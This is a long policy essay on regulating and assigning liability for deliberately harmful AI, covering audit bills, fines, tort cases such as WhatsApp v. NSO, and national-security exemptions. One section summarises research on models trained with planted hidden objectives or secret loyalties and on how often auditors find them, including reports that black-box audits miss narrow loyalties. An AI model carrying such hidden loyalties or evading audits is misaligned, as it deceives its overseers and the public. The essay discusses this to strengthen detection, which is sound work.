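An agency can also serve the president rather than the companies. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, warns that a cabinet-level regulator would politicise decisions about which models may proceed. The unexplained order against Anthropic in June 2026 makes this hard to dismiss. A president who wanted a model loyal to him could demand one as a condition of a licence. This is a good argument for making the agency give written reasons and letting a court review them quickly.

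When Hawley and Blumenthal launched their bill, the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Delay matters less under this bill than its critics suggest, because a developer doesn't have to wait for a good result. It would matter a great deal under the Sanders and Casar bill, since nobody knows how long the new agency would take to write its rules. A fixed deadline for each review would limit the delay, but it would reward a dishonest developer for answering questions slowly, so time officials spend waiting for documents shouldn't count toward the deadline.

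Giving the Department of Energy the weights of every leading model would also create a security risk, because a foreign spy could steal them all by breaking into one place. Officials could reduce this risk by testing on the developer's premises, but the developer could then interfere with the tests more easily. The department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, so I would probably accept a small number of government copies, kept at the security level that the most capable model requires.

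None of these bills is close to becoming law. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows that the Hawley and Blumenthal bill hadn't moved since the Senate referred it to a committee in September 2025. Every unfinished bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, but the next Congress may be more willing to act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend even the internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would override state AI laws. Such an override is far less likely after the Democrats' victory in November, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*,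 although the president can still veto any bill and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Whether auditors can find a planted objective

A licence or an audit helps against a secret loyalty in a model only if testers can find it. Researchers have tried to measure how well testers can do this by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to discover it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed its automated scoring system would reward, including silly things such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then tried to find the objective without being told what it was. All three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result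 suggests that this access matters a lot.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent, rather than a human team, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It counted as successful if any guess was right.

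The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only an ordinary chat interface. Its best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts for the suspect model, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse than this on average, and one reduced the rate to 22.3%. The successful teams in Marks and colleagues' study could also read the training data, so these results don't contradict theirs. The agent often failed to make good use of evidence its tools had found, so a better agent, or one working with experienced people, might do considerably better.

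The averages also conceal large differences between behaviours. With the chat interface, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Some behaviours appear in many conversations and others only in particular situations, and a developer planting a harmful behaviour would presumably choose one that rarely appears. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a regulator who accused a company of ten plots, only one of them real, would struggle to persuade a judge.

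The experiment closest to a real secret loyalty had worse results. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a model detected nothing unless they knew whom it served, and even then they detected little. The study also found that checking the model's training data did reveal the planted examples.

The law should give auditors the training data. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill explicitly mentions training data, while in Illinois an auditor would have to argue that it was "reasonably necessary". A dishonest developer might hand over an incomplete set, so the law should also require developers to keep a tamper-evident record of the data as training happens. Auditors could then compare that record with the data they receive.

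Several audits would also help. If each had a 58% chance of success and they were independent, two would find the hidden behaviour about 82% of the time (1 − 0.42²). But two firms using the same tools would probably miss the same things, so the second should use different methods. There may not be enough good auditors for this. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the CCIA, a technology trade association, opposed the Illinois requirement by arguing that no credible independent audit industry exists yet. That may be true in 2026, but a legal requirement that begins in 2028 gives people a reason to create one.

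### Volkswagen's emissions tests

US regulators certified the emissions of each diesel model Volkswagen sold in the country, which was the equivalent of a licence. From about 2008, Volkswagen sold cars with software that switched on the full pollution controls only when it recognised an official laboratory test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

Outside researchers, not regulators, discovered the excess emissions that exposed Volkswagen's cheating. The non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation paid a team at West Virginia University well under $100,000 to measure emissions from a few diesel cars on ordinary roads. The team wasn't looking for fraud. It published its results in May 2014, and Volkswagen spent over a year blaming technical problems and offering a recall that didn't fix the emissions. The company confessed in September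 2015, about seven years after it began selling the cars.

American regulators licensed Volkswagen's diesel cars for years without detecting the cheating, but eventually uncovered it by withholding approval for new ones. They said they wouldn't approve the 2016 models until the company explained its emissions test results. An employee then told Californian officials about the cheating software, against his supervisors' instructions, according to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty.

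About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. By 2020, the affair had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation, repairs and legal fees, or about 14% of its revenue for 2015. American courts sent two of its employees to prison, one for 40 months and one for seven years.

Auditors of AI models can copy the researchers' method by buying access anonymously, using the model as ordinary customers do, and comparing its behaviour with what the developer showed the regulator. They should also check that the weights in use are the ones they tested. A secret loyalty is harder to detect than excess emissions. The researchers knew what to measure, and the cars polluted too much on every drive, whereas a model with a secret loyalty might behave normally until the plotter acts.

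### Protecting employees who know

An employee who helped plant the loyalty, or saw odd examples in the training data, could save an auditor a lot of work. Whistleblower laws make it safer for such people to talk. California's protection has applied since January 2026. It covers employees who tell regulators or their employer about violations or dangers to the public from catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Illinois's protection starts in January 2027. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they also protect contractors and former employees.

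The whistleblower protections in state AI laws are narrower than they look. The Illinois act itself protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who notices something strange while cleaning training data may not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. It would be simpler to protect everyone who works for the developer, including contractors.

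A large developer in Illinois must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to any employee who uses it. Officers and directors receive the reports each quarter, except those the employee has accused. Excluding the accused is sensible, but if the chief executive planted the loyalty, his closest colleagues may still read the complaint. The act lets employees report directly to the attorney general, and those who suspect the leadership should do so.

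Legal protection doesn't make up for a lost career, so a reward might persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. At those rates, a $1.95 billion AI fine would yield at least $195 million, while a $1 million fine would yield at most $300,000. The smaller reward may be less than an engineer at a leading laboratory would lose by leaving.

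Whistleblower laws work best when enough people know what a company is hiding. A company that divides the work so that nobody sees the whole plan has fewer potential whistleblowers, and each of them has less to report. A regulator that receives no reports from a company with thousands of employees has reason to check whether those employees know about the reporting channel and trust it.

### How large a fine must be

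A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year would take in enough to pay a $1 million fine in about eight minutes and a $3 million fine in about 24. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.95 billion, or about eleven days of revenue.

Whether a fine deters concealment depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. If a developer gains $500 million by hiding a problem and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, a $1.95 billion fine has an expected cost of $195 million, so concealment still pays. The fine would have to exceed $5 billion, ten times the gain, to make concealment unprofitable. If the company must also give up the gain when it gets caught, the fine has to exceed only $4.5 billion, because the forfeited $500 million counts toward the same $5 billion total.

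| Penalty for a developer with $65 billion in revenue | Largest gain it deters at a 1 in 10 chance of detection | Largest gain it deters at a 1 in 2 chance |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Illinois, one repeat violation: $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill, minimum for one year: $365 million | $36.5 million | $182.5 million |
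| EU maximum: $1.95 billion | $195 million | $975 million |

States count each violation separately, so ten violations in Illinois could cost this developer $28 million, which it would earn in less than four hours. Companies also lose customers and investors when they get caught, so the table somewhat understates deterrence. Even so, no plausible number of violations would make the state fines matter to a company of this size.

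Better detection can deter as much as a bigger fine. In the $500 million example, the EU's maximum fine becomes a deterrent once the chance of detection passes about 26%. Audits with access to training data might reach that rate for some kinds of concealment. A legislature that can't agree on enormous fines could fund auditors and whistleblower rewards instead.

The calculation assumes that the developer wants money. A fine of 3% of turnover won't deter someone who plants a secret loyalty in a model to take over a government, because if he succeeds, he will control the authority that collects the fine. Prison might deter his engineers, who share the risk and have less to gain. Stopping the plotter himself requires finding the loyalty before the army or anyone else depends on the model, and having the legal power to block the model's release.

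## Liability when the harm was intended

Fines depend on a regulator that notices a violation and wants to act on it. Civil liability lets victims sue and collect any compensation themselves. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes should also be willing to spend money on preventing it, and usually knows better than any official where to spend it.

A victim of deliberately harmful AI might sue the company that intended the harm, a developer whose model someone else stole or misused, or a foreign state. The company that intended the harm is the easiest to blame, but it may have hidden its money. A foreign state can afford to pay damages but is very hard to sue. Victims will therefore often sue the developer, even though its only fault may be poor security.

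### A company that meant the harm

In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, people intend a result if they want it or know it is substantially certain to follow. A seller who knows that a ministry will use a hacking model on journalists therefore intends that result, even if the seller only wanted the money. Victims usually have to show only that their account is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. American courts can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant.

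The closest precedent is WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the phone spyware Pegasus to governments. Pegasus isn't an AI model, but NSO's business is much like that of the imaginary Texas company that sold a hacking model to an interior ministry. In 2019, attackers used a flaw in WhatsApp to target about 1,400 accounts. The users included journalists, human rights advocates and government officials in 20 countries, according to Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*.

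NSO's first defence was that it had acted for foreign governments and so should share their officials' immunity. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2021 because Congress had already decided which organisations can claim a state's immunity, and a private company that no state owns isn't one of them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. A company that builds harmful AI for a government should therefore expect to answer for it in an American court, even if the government doesn't have to.

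NSO then tried to withhold the Pegasus code, calling it a state secret that it couldn't legally produce in the United States, according to Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp. NSO lost that argument too, and Judge Phyllis Hamilton penalised it for failing to hand over the code properly. In December 2024 she held NSO liable for the hacking. The following May a jury awarded WhatsApp more than $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to SecurityWeek (2025).

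The punitive award was about 376 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court had said that few awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Scroll.in's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users* reports that Hamilton found NSO's conduct was not "particularly egregious" enough to justify the jury's figure. In October 2025 she cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. The whole award was then less than NSO's standard price for a single sale to a European government, which trial testimony had put at $7 million.

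The compensation was small because it covered only WhatsApp's costs in responding to the attack. The people NSO's customers spied on weren't parties to the case, so the jury didn't put a value on what happened to them.

The injunction probably matters more than the damages. Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO had said such an order could "put NSO's entire enterprise at risk", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But she refused to bind foreign governments, because they weren't parties to the lawsuit, or to protect users of Facebook and Instagram, because WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, had presented no evidence about them (Wombatech, 2025).

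Enforcing the order has been difficult. In June 2026, Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over an attempt to trick fewer than ten users, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon, into clicking malicious links. A Meta engineer said he also found 23 new accounts with signs of NSO testing, but the company wouldn't fully explain how he found them, because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection. Hamilton denied the request on 16 October for lack of "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing similar information.

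An AI developer that sues someone for misusing its hosted model would likewise have to either reveal how it connected the accounts or keep its methods secret and perhaps lose. A court could reduce the problem by appointing an expert to examine the methods in private and report whether they are reliable, though NSO would be right to insist that its own lawyers be allowed to question the expert.

NSO has appealed the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). NSO was still filing briefs in August 2026.

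WhatsApp had advantages that most victims lack. It is an American company with servers in California, a federal hacking law gives it a right to sue, and its owner, Meta, could pay lawyers for six years. When a group of Salvadoran journalists sued NSO, the court dismissed their case because it considered California an inconvenient place to hear it, and the journalists appealed. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that this reasoning no longer holds, since NSO's witnesses managed to testify in California in the WhatsApp case.

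Foreign victims of American companies also lost one of their main ways to sue in June 2026. The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) said that China had used surveillance technology developed by Cisco to persecute them for their religious beliefs. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges may not create new rights to sue under that statute. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act covers people who subject someone to torture, but not people who help the torturers, so the claim against two Cisco executives failed too.

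The military contractor CACI (2026) has since argued that *Cisco* invalidates a judgment against it over the torture of detainees in Iraq. Victims can still try ordinary claims under state or foreign law, but an AI company that helps a foreign police force find dissidents now faces less legal risk in American courts. The Supreme Court's reasoning leaves Congress free to change this, and Congress could make much of that change by adding the words "or knowingly assists" to the torture statute.

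Executives are worth suing personally, because a company can close and leave its debts unpaid. In American law, directors who order or take part in a wrong are personally liable for it, even if they were acting for the company. They usually can't use bankruptcy to escape a debt for a wilful and malicious injury. But a victim has to prove what each director did, so dividing knowledge among the staff protects directors here too. WhatsApp sued only NSO and its parent company. Criminal courts may hold executives responsible where civil suits don't. Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) describes a Greek judgment this year as the first criminal conviction of spyware executives anywhere.

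### A developer whose model someone stole

Suppose thieves steal an unreleased model from a developer and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies and the hospital loses its records. Nobody can find the thieves, so the patient's family and the hospital both sue the developer.

The ordinary claim is negligence. The family has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the death. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test of carelessness, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. If better security would reduce the yearly chance of such an attack from 5% to 1%, and the attack would cause $10 billion of harm, the security is worth up to 4% of $10 billion, or $400 million a year. Nobody knows these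 probabilities accurately, so a court would probably also look at published standards such as RAND's security levels.

The developer's best defence is that the thieves caused the harm. Courts traditionally treated a stranger's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. For example, victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the company that allegedly made the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed their claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because the company couldn't have foreseen that someone would use its product to bomb a building.

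However, a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who fits a broken lock can still be liable for a burglary. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against the airlines and their security companies, because airport screening was supposed to prevent dangers such as hijackers crashing a plane.

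A case over stolen model weights would be closer to the airport case than to the fertiliser case. Leading developers publish frameworks in which they identify theft as a danger and describe the cyberattacks and weapons that a thief could build, so they can hardly claim later that they didn't foresee the theft or the harm that followed.

The family could still lose on causation. If a top-priority state operation would have beaten even excellent security, the developer's poor security made no difference. The developer could also argue that the thieves would have done the same damage with a model anyone can download. Both arguments will often be true. But they mean a developer benefits from facing a very strong attacker, so a legislature could require the developer to prove them rather than requiring the family to disprove them.

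Under strict liability, a developer would be liable for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and some scholars want them to add developing advanced AI. But it may not make a developer liable for harm that someone else intended. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), an unknown person blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, which flooded the shop below. The court held that the building's occupier wasn't strictly liable for a stranger's malicious act. A statute that imposes strict liability on developers should expressly cover harm caused with stolen AI.

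### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved this date a day earlier, so older summaries give 9 December.

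The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose its evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it can't exclude its liability by contract.

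The directive is much less generous about who may claim. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The hospital therefore can't claim for its records. The patient's family could claim for the death, but a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence may protect a company whose unreleased model was stolen, even if it was the most dangerous model the company had.

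However, a developer might have lost the exemption before the theft if its engineers had been using the model in its Paris office. Under the directive, "putting into service" includes a product's first commercial use in the Union, and a company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A court would have to decide whether this internal use is enough.

Liability is easier to establish when the company released the model. Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective should consider cybersecurity requirements, and a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the defect also contributed to the damage. A company therefore couldn't avoid paying a patient's family merely because a criminal exploited a security flaw it had left in the model. If the criminal retrained the model first, the company would argue that the defect appeared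 after release. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover a hobbyist who publishes a model, though it probably covers a company that publishes one to attract customers.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses such as the hospital. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital now has to rely on the ordinary negligence law of its member state, without the directive's rules on disclosure and presumption.

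### American bills for and against developers

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for a system that is unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way. Unlike the EU directive, the bill covers financial losses and lets businesses claim compensation.

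A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Developers who publish model weights now know that someone will train away the safeguards, so this exception may protect them less than they hope.

The bill covers stolen weights poorly. Strict liability depends on the model's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", but an unreleased model has been neither sold nor distributed. The family would have to argue that guarding the weights poorly was careless "design", which the bill defines as including training, testing and auditing but not security. Adding one sentence on protecting weights would fix this.

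The bill is more useful against foreign companies. A foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering its system there. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could instead recover damages from the business that deployed the system. This would be hard on a small company that bought a chatbot in good faith, but it would make buyers ask whether their supplier could pay for a disaster.

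Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. A better, narrower objection seems to be that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it passed. National Law Review notes that this could raise due process problems, and punishing a company under rules that didn't exist when it acted can't make it act more carefully. The bill appears not to have moved since its introduction.

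Other legislators want to protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would free developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a mass-casualty weapon or from criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol until release. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic backed a rival one. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bar was "very low".

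The exception for intentional harm does not help victims of ordinary carelessness. If a developer published the right documents, followed them, and carelessly let a thief take a model that was then used to help make a biological weapon, the victims might get no compensation from anyone. Strangely, the shield also applies only above a threshold, so a developer could owe compensation if its model injured 99 people but might not if it injured 100. The bill ties its conditions to a model's release, so it is unclear whether a developer could use the shield for weights stolen before release.

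SB 3444 didn't pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page shows that the Senate sent it back to a committee in May 2026. An opposing Illinois bill, SB 3590, would have created product liability for AI developers.

Congress could also shield developers indirectly, by overriding state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such plan in the House. Senate negotiators paired their proposed override with a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan. In October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make developers easier to sue. Negligence is mostly state law that judges made over centuries, so anyone drafting an override should specify whether negligence claims survive, because developers will otherwise argue that they don't.

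### Suing a foreign state

Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, nobody can sue a foreign state in an American court unless an exception applies. One exception covers commercial activity, so a government that sold a defective AI product might be sued over it. Another covers injury, death or loss of property in the United States that results from a foreign state's wrongful act. Separate exceptions cover terrorism.

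*Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017) shows how little the injury exception helps victims of internet spying. An American citizen in Maryland, who used the name Kidane in court, opened an email attachment that secretly installed FinSpy, a program that recorded his internet calls and monitored his family's computer use. Kidane said Ethiopia was responsible. The appeals court in Washington dismissed his claim because the exception requires the whole wrong to happen in the United States, and both the plan to spy on him and the work on the software had happened abroad.

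On this reasoning, a state may lose its immunity if it sends an agent to Maryland to plant a recorder, but keeps it if it does the same thing from a computer in its own territory. States will almost always use harmful AI remotely, so the rule excludes most of the cases that matter. In 2016 Congress relaxed the rule for international terrorism that causes physical injury or death in the United States, wherever the state acted. The family of the dead hospital patient might therefore have a claim if they could prove which state attacked and that the attack was terrorism, but Kidane still wouldn't.

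English courts have been more willing to let victims sue. In *Al-Masarir v. Saudi Arabia* (2022), the High Court allowed a satirist in London to sue over spyware on his phones, because the British statute doesn't require every part of the wrong to happen in the United Kingdom. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in a 2024 case against Bahrain, though the Supreme Court may have ruled on the issue since.

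Members of Congress have proposed an exception to foreign sovereign immunity for cyberattacks more than once. The main objection is that other countries would copy it and let their own citizens sue the United States, whose agencies also break into foreign computers. That is a good reason for officials to dislike the idea, but a weak justification for denying Kidane a remedy.

A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit against a state may still be unable to collect any money. In March 2025, a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri more than $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. China had taken no part in the case and rejected the ruling. Most of a state's property abroad, such as its embassies, is separately immune from seizure.

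Because the government is immune and its supplier is not, lawsuits mostly put pressure on suppliers like NSO. This could make it harder for small states to buy harmful AI, but a large state can build its own.

### When the defendant can't pay

Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and its model could cause $1 trillion of harm. The developer can lose at most $100 billion. A precaution that reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point would reduce the expected harm by $10 billion but the developer's expected loss by only $1 billion. If the precaution costs $3 billion, a developer that cares only about money won't take it.

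Economists call a defendant's inability to pay full damages the judgment-proof problem. A malicious company can deliberately make it worse by putting its most dangerous project into a subsidiary with a few rented chips and no savings. Courts can sometimes make the parent company pay, but they do so reluctantly. When a rich developer moves its riskiest work into a company with almost no assets, that suggests its lawyers have considered how to limit its liability.

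One remedy is to require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a dangerous model. An insurer with billions at stake would inspect the developer's security and charge more if it was poor. The American nuclear industry has worked this way since 1957. Each operator buys its own cover, now about $500 million per reactor, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that. The total available is around $16 billion, which is a lot for a reactor accident but would cover less than 2% of $1 trillion in damage.

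Insurance has a more basic problem when the harm was intended, because insurers don't normally pay for damage that a policyholder meant to cause, and California law forbids them to. Compulsory insurance would therefore help the victims of a careless developer but not those of a malevolent one. Legislators could require insurers to pay the victims anyway and then recover the money from the culprit. English law has a similar rule for cars, under which the motor insurance industry must compensate people whom a driver deliberately runs over. However, insurers can price car crashes because they are frequent and fairly small, and they wouldn't know how to price the risk of a coup.

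Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages after a smaller incident that could easily have become a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money to do so.

Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss. The developer's assets don't cover $900 billion of the disaster, so it can ignore $900 million of expected harm. To make it take that harm into account, a court would have to award $9 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, since a 1 in 10 chance of paying $9 billion costs $900 million on average.

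Weil's proposal would give developers a reason to care about disasters that would bankrupt them. But if the near miss did $10 million of damage, the punitive award would be 900 times the compensation. Hamilton cut an award with a much lower ratio against a company that had hacked people on purpose. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, a hundredth of what the calculation requires. Courts would also have to award punitive damages without the malice or recklessness they normally require. And they would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. If the real chance were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $900 million instead of $9 billion.

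Some near misses would never reach a court. If guards catch a thief halfway through copying the weights, nobody outside the company has suffered a loss, so nobody can sue. A regulator could penalize the developer, but that would give the developer a strong reason not to report the attempted theft. Exempting developers that report promptly would reduce this problem for honest companies, but a company that arranged the theft itself would still not report it.

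## Restraining one's own government

Regulators, courts and police can restrain a company only if their government lets them. Sometimes the government itself is building or buying the harmful system, such as software that picks out members of the opposition for arrest. The officials who would enforce AI law against that project work for the same leader as the officials running it. Most AI laws also exempt defence and national security, so they may not apply to the project.

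### What the exemptions leave out

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). This exempts private contractors as well as ministries, so a company that builds a system solely for an intelligence service has no duties under the Act, even if the system manipulates people in ways that Article 5 forbids.

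The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption too narrowly, as covering systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes. Under recital 24, which the German consultancy DATUREX reprints, an army's military use of a civilian system is also exempt.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells one system to both an intelligence service and the police has to meet the Act's requirements, although the intelligence service can still use the system for exempt purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) concludes that such suppliers will have to develop two versions, but they could instead sell the compliant version to both customers. The Act also applies when the police take over a system that the army bought first.

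The Framework Convention on AI from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has looser exemptions than the EU AI Act. A state that joins doesn't have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" without these conditions. Because "related to" is much broader than the AI Act's "exclusively", a state could exempt a system that it uses for both counterterrorism and ordinary policing.

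The closest American equivalent is memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, in which the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to manage AI that affects people's rights or safety. It excludes AI in a "national security system". Federal law defines this to include systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons, whether an agency or its contractor operates them, but not routine office systems such as payroll. The memorandum is an instruction from the president's staff, so a president can withdraw it at any time and a citizen can't sue to enforce it.

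| System | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | US memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's tracking system, built only for an intelligence service | Exempt | Exempt if the state chooses | Exempt |
| Commercial chatbot that an army uses to plan attacks | The army's use is exempt; the seller's civilian business isn't | Exempt | Exempt |
| The same chatbot in the army's payroll office | Arguable | Arguable | Covered |
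| Military face-recognition system that the police start using | Covered | Covered, unless the state links the work to national security | Covered for federal police, unless they use it for intelligence |

The EU's formal reason for its exemption is that the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state, according to a Commission proposal on EU Monitor. According to Recital 24, international law is also a more suitable framework for military AI. Governments have a practical reason too, since publishing details of their systems would help an enemy defeat them.

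Critics reply that other human rights treaties manage without such exemptions. ECNL (2023), a European civil-society group, pointed out during the convention's negotiation that those treaties let states restrict rights for national security only through clear laws and only where necessary and proportionate. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national-security clause a "blanket exemption". This is a slight exaggeration, since human rights law still applies, and the Council of Europe (2024) said in its explanatory report that the convention wasn't meant to create new human rights. People instead lose the protection of the convention's extra duties, such as transparency and oversight.

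The criticism of the EU exemption is more serious. In 2020 the EU's highest court held in *La Quadrature du Net* that the national-security exception to EU law covers only what governments do themselves, not the duties they impose on private companies. Verfassungsblog argues that exempting contractors may conflict with this ruling, and reports fears that governments will describe border control as national security to escape the Act. The need for secrecy doesn't justify having no rules, because an inspector with a security clearance could check whether an intelligence service was using a forbidden system without publishing anything.

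### The law that still applies

A government programme that is exempt from AI law can still be illegal under older laws, but enforcing most of those laws depends on someone discovering the programme.

| Check | Who can use it | Whether they would learn of a secret programme |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights | People whom the programme harms | Usually only after a leak or an arrest |
| Surveillance law | Judges who approve surveillance; criminal defendants; companies that receive orders | Judges hear mainly from the government; defendants should learn if prosecutors use the evidence |
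| Weapons reviews under the law of armed conflict | Military lawyers | Yes, if officials submit the system for review |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior defence officials | Yes, but they work for the defence secretary |
| Budget control | Legislators | Sometimes only a few committee leaders |
| Inspectors general | The inspector, often after an employee complains | If staff talk and the department cooperates |

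Secrecy can make constitutional rights almost impossible to enforce. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged an American surveillance law because they often spoke to people abroad whom the government might be monitoring. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers couldn't show that interception of their calls was "certainly impending", though the evidence they needed was secret. By contrast, since *Klass v. Germany* (1978) the European Court of Human Rights has sometimes let people challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that anyone spied on them.

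Surveillance law also restricts the collection of information more than its analysis. American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI can combine millions of these records into detailed accounts of people's lives, so mass surveillance might be legal even though no legislature voted for it. European governments have less freedom to do this. According to Verfassungsblog, EU data-protection law still applies when an intelligence service uses personal data that private companies collected.

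Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but the Defense Department requires similar reviews. Military lawyers normally carry out these reviews in private, and outsiders can't appeal the results. The law of armed conflict also doesn't cover a government that uses a weapon against its own citizens in peacetime.

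The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way. Many weapons that select and attack targets on their own need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. The directive excludes cyber weapons. The department can rewrite the directive without Congress's consent, although it has to tell the defence committees, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

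Congress can refuse to pay for a programme, but it funds secret ones through classified parts of the budget. The defence secretary can limit reports on the most sensitive programmes to the leaders of a few committees, who can't discuss what they learn with other members.

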